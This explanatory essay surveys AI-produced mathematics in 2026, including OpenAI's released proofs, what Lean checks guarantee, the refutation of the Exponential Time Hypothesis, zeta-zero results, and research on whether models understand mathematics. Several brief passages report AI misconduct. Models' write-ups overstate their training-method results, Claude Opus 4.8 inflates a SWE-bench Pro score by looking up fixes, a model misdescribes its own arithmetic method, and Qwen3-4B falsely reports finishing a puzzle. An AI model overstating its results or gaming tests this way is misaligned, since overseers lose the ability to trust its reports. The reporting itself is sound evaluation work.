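The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and that the other two relied on that argument. Leech and colleagues counted another 14 proofs that needed repairs in the first few days, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

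The strongest results answer famous questions, so the Erdős mistake is unlikely to recur there. They include a faster method for multiplying matrices and a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can efficiently approximate the best solution to certain problems. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow listed both in the blog post *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) and wrote that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had progressed more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades.

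Some of the less famous problems may still turn out to have published solutions. It is also hard to tell how much of a proof comes from earlier work if its citations are incomplete. OpenAI has promised better citations in future releases. Mathematicians had already complained about the company's academic standards in August, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026).

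### What a check in Lean guarantees

Nobody can quickly referee 722 research papers, but about 45% of them came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. If the checker accepts the code, the theorem as stated there follows from the axioms the proof uses, and the reader doesn't have to trust the author or follow the argument to know that.

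The reader does have to check that the theorem in the code is the one in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean in mathematics, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean will still accept it as well-formed, but it can't be proved. A subtler mistake can turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and Lean will then accept a proof of the easy one.

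An expert can spot the problem with a two-line statement at once, but other statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines of its code, and the Xena post says its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of the important ones carefully.

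The code may also cover less than the paper. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI released the code alongside the paper and had not claimed that it proved more.

Someone also has to run the check, which can be difficult. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is 13 million lines long. The Xena post describes running out of memory while trying to compile the proof, and succeeding only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean itself has had at least one soundness bug, an error that could let a false proof through. Testers can guard against such errors with a second, independent checker, and they can list the axioms a proof uses to check that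 it doesn't assume its own conclusion.

By mid-November, many of OpenAI's papers had not yet undergone all these tests, though the Xena author had no reason to expect failures. Formalization still greatly reduces the work of checking. noze describes a release with 12 main results in 249 pages, where a reader who trusts Lean needs to check only 12 statements.

Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show where the proof came from. Andrew Wiles completed his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and a model could draw on the published argument while writing valid code. Testers therefore need both Lean checks, to guard against faulty grading, and open problems, to guard against memorized solutions.

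### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Later in October, models at two companies refuted one of the main assumptions of theoretical computer science. It concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. An example with four variables, each true or false, is

(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d).

The question is whether some choice of values makes every bracket true. Here, setting a and c to true works. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, so trying them all would take too long for large n. Uwe Schöning's 1999 algorithm takes only about (4/3)ⁿ steps, which is 2^(0.415n). Later work lowered the 0.415, but never to zero.

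In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that this was unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps. Fortnow explains the refutation in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). OpenAI's algorithm handles formulas with n variables and m brackets of any fixed size in time

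(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)).

The O stands for a constant factor that doesn't depend on n. The fraction multiplying n in the exponent was new. It shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually drops below any positive constant c. It shrinks very slowly, as these values show (with logarithms to base 2 and the constant left out).

| Number of variables | log log n / √(log n) |
|---|---|
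| 2¹⁶ = 65,536 | 1 |
| 2⁶⁴ | 0.75 |
| 2²⁵⁶ | 0.5 |
| 2¹⁰²⁴ | 0.31 |
| 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | 0.06 |

The algorithm has no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out from the paper's settings that the version with this time bound tries every possible choice whenever there are fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and brackets. The observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Szeider also compared OpenAI's Lean statement with the paper, as the Xena post asks, and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

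Many theorems of the form "if ETH is true, this problem is hard" no longer give a reason to think the problem is hard, though it may still be. The algorithm doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT adds too many variables. It also doesn't settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

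An internal Claude model at Anthropic separately refuted the exponential time hypothesis. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that the model found the core algorithm on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and the result has a Lean proof too.

Recall is a very poor explanation for this result, because there was no refutation to remember, and a model that repeated the views in its training data would have treated ETH as a sensible assumption. People could also follow the argument. Two computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, posted simpler versions within days, and Cook described another simplification a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

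### The zeros of the Riemann zeta function

The October release also contained a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous problem in mathematics. The zeta function equals zero at certain points in the strip of the plane where the horizontal coordinate is between 0 and 1. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all of these points lie on the strip's centre line, where the coordinate is 1/2.

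Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in thin regions along the strip's edges that narrow further up. OpenAI's model proved in 199 pages that there are no zeros to the right of 7/8. By symmetry, there are none to the left of 1/8, so the proof rules out a quarter of the strip. The zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Leaving aside slower-growing factors, the new result limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below x to about x^(7/8), while the full hypothesis would limit it to about x^(1/2). For x = 10¹⁶, these limits are 10¹⁴ and 10⁸.

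This result is easier to trust than most because, as Leech and colleagues note, the Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematics library. But it is less typical of what the model can do in three hours, because OpenAI did not use its usual procedure to obtain it.

### New ideas or known ones recombined

The zeta paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, though it also proves a new result of a type called a sieve. Anthropic's 3-SAT paper cites 92 works, including papers from 2024 and 2026 on tensors, which are grids of numbers in three or more dimensions. Recent human work may have brought the refutation within reach, which would help explain why two companies' models found it in the same month. Both models may also have only recently become strong enough to find it.

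In Chollet's account of o3, a model that can adapt differs from one that retrieves a stored answer because it can recombine known procedures. Human mathematicians also build most of their proofs from known parts. Finding which parts fit together was evidently hard, because specialists who knew the literature had not done it.

It is less clear whether models can go beyond this. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that the papers contain clever new ideas, and he expects mathematicians who understand them to find further uses for them, some practical. Fortnow is more doubtful about the hardest questions. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he says he believes that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI will not come up with on its own. He also admits that his last forecast was wrong. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way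 from filling in the details of his proofs, but within five years it was finding proofs itself.

Heavy practice may also have contributed. Lean can check proofs automatically, so developers can use it in RLVR to reward a model for valid proofs. That would train the model to write proofs in general, a much broader skill than answering AIME questions. The 372 problems come from most of the main areas of mathematics, so practice on one familiar type of problem cannot explain the results.

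### A research problem where two models failed

Models' success on open mathematics problems has not carried over evenly to other research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI described an experiment that asked models to invent a method for training AI models. Researchers had recently found a good method, which the first two models tested had never seen. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

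Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about whether models can invent one. Neither fully solved the task, so exposure to the method was evidently not enough for them to make it work.

This was a single task, and a model that fails at more than nine in ten open mathematics problems could easily fail at one problem in machine learning. The models were also different from the unreleased one that produced the October proofs. But the way results are checked probably matters too. A proof is either valid or not, and a model can check each step as it goes. To evaluate a training method, the model has to run experiments that cost money and give noisy results, then judge whether a small improvement is real.

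### Which models the evidence covers

The proofs show that the internal OpenAI and Anthropic models that wrote them can solve some hard problems whose solutions were in nobody's training data. The general claim that language models can only repeat what they have read is therefore wrong.

The proofs do not validate the benchmark scores of o1, R1 or other earlier models. If R1's training data included reworded AIME problems, they raised its score in January 2025, and proofs by another company's model in 2026 do not change that. The later models were also trained differently, and OpenAI has not shown that o1 already had a weaker form of the ability behind the proofs.

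Even a very capable model can have an inflated score. Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro was inflated because the model looked up fixes, many of which it could have written itself.

R1 is the easiest of the early models to test this way now, because anyone can still download it and its base model's data ended in July 2024. A tester could give it problems that were open then and have been solved since, starting with those that have short solutions. A few valid proofs would be strong evidence that it can do more than recall. If it solved none, that would be only weak evidence that its AIME score came from recall, because at least one mathematician had tried and failed to solve even the easiest of these problems, while an AIME problem is meant for a school student to solve in about twelve minutes.

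## What correct answers leave untested

A correct answer shows that a model could solve that problem on that occasion. People who ask whether models understand mathematics often want to know more than this, but they differ in what they want to know.

### Four meanings of understanding

Understanding can mean succeeding across varied cases, which altered problems and new contests test. It can also mean using a concept consistently. Someone who understands prime numbers can define them, recognise them, give examples and notice when a proof misuses them. AIME tests only whether a model can use a concept to reach an answer.

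François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. Two models with the same AIME score could differ greatly by this measure if one had trained on a thousand problems and the other on a million.

Mathematicians often use "understanding" to mean insight that one person can explain to another. They want to know why a theorem is true and what else they can prove with the idea behind it. A three-digit answer contains none of that insight, and even a valid proof may contain little of it.

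Nwadike and colleagues use narrower terms. They define memorization as near-exact recall of a text, and comprehension as learned associations that still hold when the text is paraphrased. They define reasoning as a search in which each step, and the decision to stop, depends on the results so far. Comprehension here means less than it does in everyday use, since a model can have it without working anything out.

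### Retrieving and blending examples

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argued in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that language models perform "universal approximate retrieval". On this view, a model assembles a plausible answer from many similar examples instead of looking up a stored text word for word, as a database would.

Subbarao Kambhampati's group tested language models on Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks. They replaced the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words and left the logic unchanged. The new names make no difference to an ordinary planning program, but early language models solved almost none of the renamed puzzles. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the original puzzles and 52.8% of the renamed ones. The drop shows that o1-preview relied heavily on familiar words, but recalling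 puzzles with similar wording can't easily explain how it solved half of the renamed ones.

The view that models succeed because they trained on similar problems is testable only if its defenders specify in advance how similar the problems must be. Otherwise they can attribute any success to some example in the training data. Evidence against the view would include scores that don't drop when testers rename everything in the problems, and valid solutions to problems that don't closely resemble any published ones. When an AI proves an open problem, it can't have retrieved the whole solution, but the proof is compatible with a looser version of the view, in which models combine small steps from many sources.

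### Correct definitions, wrong uses

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues tested whether models use concepts consistently. They chose 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to decide whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example under given constraints, and edit a text so that it became or stopped being an example.

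In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When researchers asked about the result, it correctly said that the words didn't rhyme.

The table shows the share of responses that were wrong when the model had defined the concept correctly. The last column comes from a separate test, in which a model produced an example or non-example of a concept and later judged its own work without seeing the earlier exchange.

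| Model | Recognising examples | Producing examples | Editing | Disagreed with its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| o3-mini | not tested | not tested | not tested | 1.5% |
| All models tested | 27.5% | 40% | 40% | 11% |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the figures in the first and last columns so that 100% would mean guessing. The table shows the figures before doubling. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a reply on LessWrong, accuses them of inflating the numbers. But the reply also halves the columns for producing and editing examples, which the researchers had not doubled, so its figure of 20% for those tasks is too low.

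The researchers' main argument concerns exams. Let f be one way of interpreting a concept, which labels every possible case as valid or invalid, and let f* be the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if, for every interpretation f that a person might have,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*.

A short exam can test people because they misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two exposes the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues include AIME among the tests that people trust for this reason. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does, it can answer every question on the exam correctly and still fail elsewhere. They call this a potemkin, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

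The logic is sound, but the experiment did not show that a definition is a keystone for people. The LessWrong reply points out that students memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a stricter keystone, which added several correct classifications to the definition, but it predicted later success only slightly better. Without human results, nobody can tell how unusual the models' errors were. Some of the tasks also require skills beyond understanding the concept. A model processes text as tokens, so it may have the concept of rhyme and still be poor at judging sounds.

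Reasoning models contradicted themselves much less often. R1's answers were almost always consistent with its own examples, yet it got more of the editing questions wrong than DeepSeek-V3 did. So its editing errors are unlikely to come from a concept that changes from one question to the next.

Later studies have found related problems in newer models. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes a test in which models had to spot falsified definitions. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one other model rejected. One false definition of a standby system omitted the phrase "in a primary element", so it no longer specified where the failure had to occur. The researchers suggest that reasoning models fill such gaps from their own knowledge, which a busy engineer might also do.

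In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had 24 models write and check proofs in a very simple logical language. A program could verify the proofs line by line. Models often wrote an invalid step in a proof but rejected the same step when they saw it by itself. Even the best models did this, although many of them had a good overall strategy for the proof.

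On one set of proof-writing tasks, o4-mini scored 6% and o3 scored 22%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou contrast these low scores with o4-mini's near-perfect score on AIME 2025, though the model could run Python during that exam.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, researchers at Apple started a public dispute with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of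 checkers and restacking blocks.

The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium ones, reasoning models did better. Past a certain size, every model scored close to zero, including R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

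Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model had less practice with River Crossing because the web contains fewer worked examples of it. That is plausible, but moves are also harder to choose in River Crossing, which requires some search, than in the Tower of Hanoi, where a simple rule gives every move.

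*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by Claude Opus, raised two main objections. One was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Apple's team had tested such cases and scored the models as failing them. The team later limited its analysis to fewer than six pairs, and replied that most models had already failed at three pairs, which is solvable.

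Lawsen also objected that long solutions don't fit within a model's output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not for 13. The collapse came at around eight disks, where the list needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models stop before reaching the limit, since some wrote that they would cut the list short to keep it from getting too long. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, and cutting a list short wouldn't make an earlier move illegal.

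Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. This shows that the models knew the method. It is weak evidence of anything more, because programming textbooks have used the puzzle for decades and a model could reproduce the program from memory.

### Small slips in long solutions

A model's scores can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and errors are independent, its chance of a perfect solution is p raised to the number of moves. R1 solved eight disks in 18.2% of attempts, which corresponds to p = 0.9933, or one error in about 150 moves. If that rate stayed constant, its scores would be as follows.

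| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

R1 did collapse at nine disks. The calculation also helps explain why supplying the method made no difference, since knowing what to do doesn't prevent slips. But with a constant error rate, failed attempts at eight disks would go wrong at about move 90 on average, and the reported errors came much earlier. The calculation can't explain failures on an 11-move puzzle either.

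In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran two of the puzzles with the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, so the output limit could not affect the result. The model still had trouble at about eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth legally without finishing the puzzle. But on River Crossing, Gemini solved cases with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which took about 200 moves. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, so the length of a solution does not reliably show how hard a puzzle is.

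*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many steps of a simple task models could carry out without a mistake. R1 managed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. The paper argues that failing at a long task doesn't mean a model is unable to reason. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) also attributes failures to carrying out steps rather than planning them, but reports that the collapse on larger problems still happened when models were asked to think first. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends this kind of test to nine puzzles and to models as recent as GPT-5 Pro. It describes the collapse as the point where a solution becomes too long for the model to keep track of the puzzle's state.

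Srivastava and colleagues describe a small model, Qwen3-4B, losing track of a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle. After 22 correct moves, it put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3, which the rules forbid. It continued with invalid moves and reported at move 63 that it had finished, although the puzzle takes at least 127.

Many people also fail with eight disks, as Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* concedes, though it takes Apple's side. It replies that people invented computers for this sort of tedious work, and that an AI program solved the puzzle in 1957. That is a good reason not to trust a 2025 model with a long calculation by itself, but it gives us little reason to say that the model didn't understand the puzzle, unless we say the same of the people who fail.

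### How models add numbers

Researchers can also look inside a model to see how it arrives at an answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues traced how several open models, including Llama 3, did simple arithmetic. They found neurons that each responded to a simple pattern in the numbers and made matching answers more likely. For 226 − 68, one neuron might favour answers between 150 and 180 and another might favour answers ending in 8, so both would make 158 more likely. They called this a "bag of heuristics" and concluded that the models used neither a general algorithm nor a memorised table of answers.

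*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the total and another to work out that 6 + 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. The part that handled 6 + 9 was also active in different kinds of text, such as when the model had to work out the year of a journal volume, so the model had learned something more general than one sum. But when asked how it had added the numbers, the model described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. A model's explanation is therefore not reliable evidence of how it reached its answer.

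These findings are now historical, and they concern a short calculation that a model makes before writing one token. Nwadike and colleagues explain that a model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can take before each token. When it writes out its reasoning, it can read its earlier steps and build on them, so harder problems can get more computation. A study of one-token sums therefore can't show how a reasoning model chooses the next step of a proof. Similarly, knowing that a mathematician recalls the answer to 6 + 9 doesn't tell us how they find proofs.

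### Procedures or stored answers

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) examined reasoning more directly in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They studied two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each question, they estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents affected the probability of the model's answer.

For factual questions, the training documents that most influenced the model's answer often contained that answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For mathematical questions, such as finding the slope of a line, the most influential documents almost never contained the answer. They often showed the method in a formula or code, and the same documents tended to influence the answers to many questions of the same type.

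This is good evidence that the models applied procedures to these questions instead of recalling stored answers. However, the 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data, so an answer could have been elsewhere in it. The questions were also much easier than AIME problems. And a model would learn a procedure for finding slopes by practising on slope problems, so the result is not evidence against test-specific practice.

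There is little evidence from inside models about how they solve hard problems. Tracing how a model computes a single sum takes a lot of work, and a proof may run to tens of thousands of tokens. Outsiders also can't examine the models that solved the open problems, because the companies have not released them.

### What the Fields medallists meant

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration about AI. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, reports that AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems a week earlier. Tao (2026) posted the declaration's full text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The winners accept that language models can now solve major problems in many fields, but they object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark, because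 solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight.

In the past, a solution to a famous problem reliably meant that someone had found new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that AI will produce results faster than people can absorb them, and that young mathematicians will lose the problems they used to learn from. Their concern goes back decades. Collas (2026) quotes William Thurston, also a Fields medallist, who wrote in 1994 that what mathematicians produce is "human understanding".

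The declaration is therefore about what people understand, and anyone who cites it as evidence that AI only imitates mathematics is misreading it. The medallists would still be concerned if a model had perfect insight into its own proofs but nobody learned anything from them. Conversely, mathematicians could learn a great deal from a proof that a model found by blind search.

It does resemble the argument about potemkins in one way. Solving a hard problem was a good sign of insight because people who could do it almost always had the insight, but nobody has established that this is true of models.

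In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that standards of understanding have always changed, and that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, is already too long for any one person to absorb, but people wrote it, so at least one person once understood each part. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities have spent decades rewarding mathematicians for the number of papers they publish.

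Researchers could test for this kind of insight by giving one group of mathematicians a model's proof and another group the same proof with the model's explanation, then seeing which group does better at proving related theorems. That would measure whether the explanation helps people understand, which neither a benchmark score nor a check in Lean can do.
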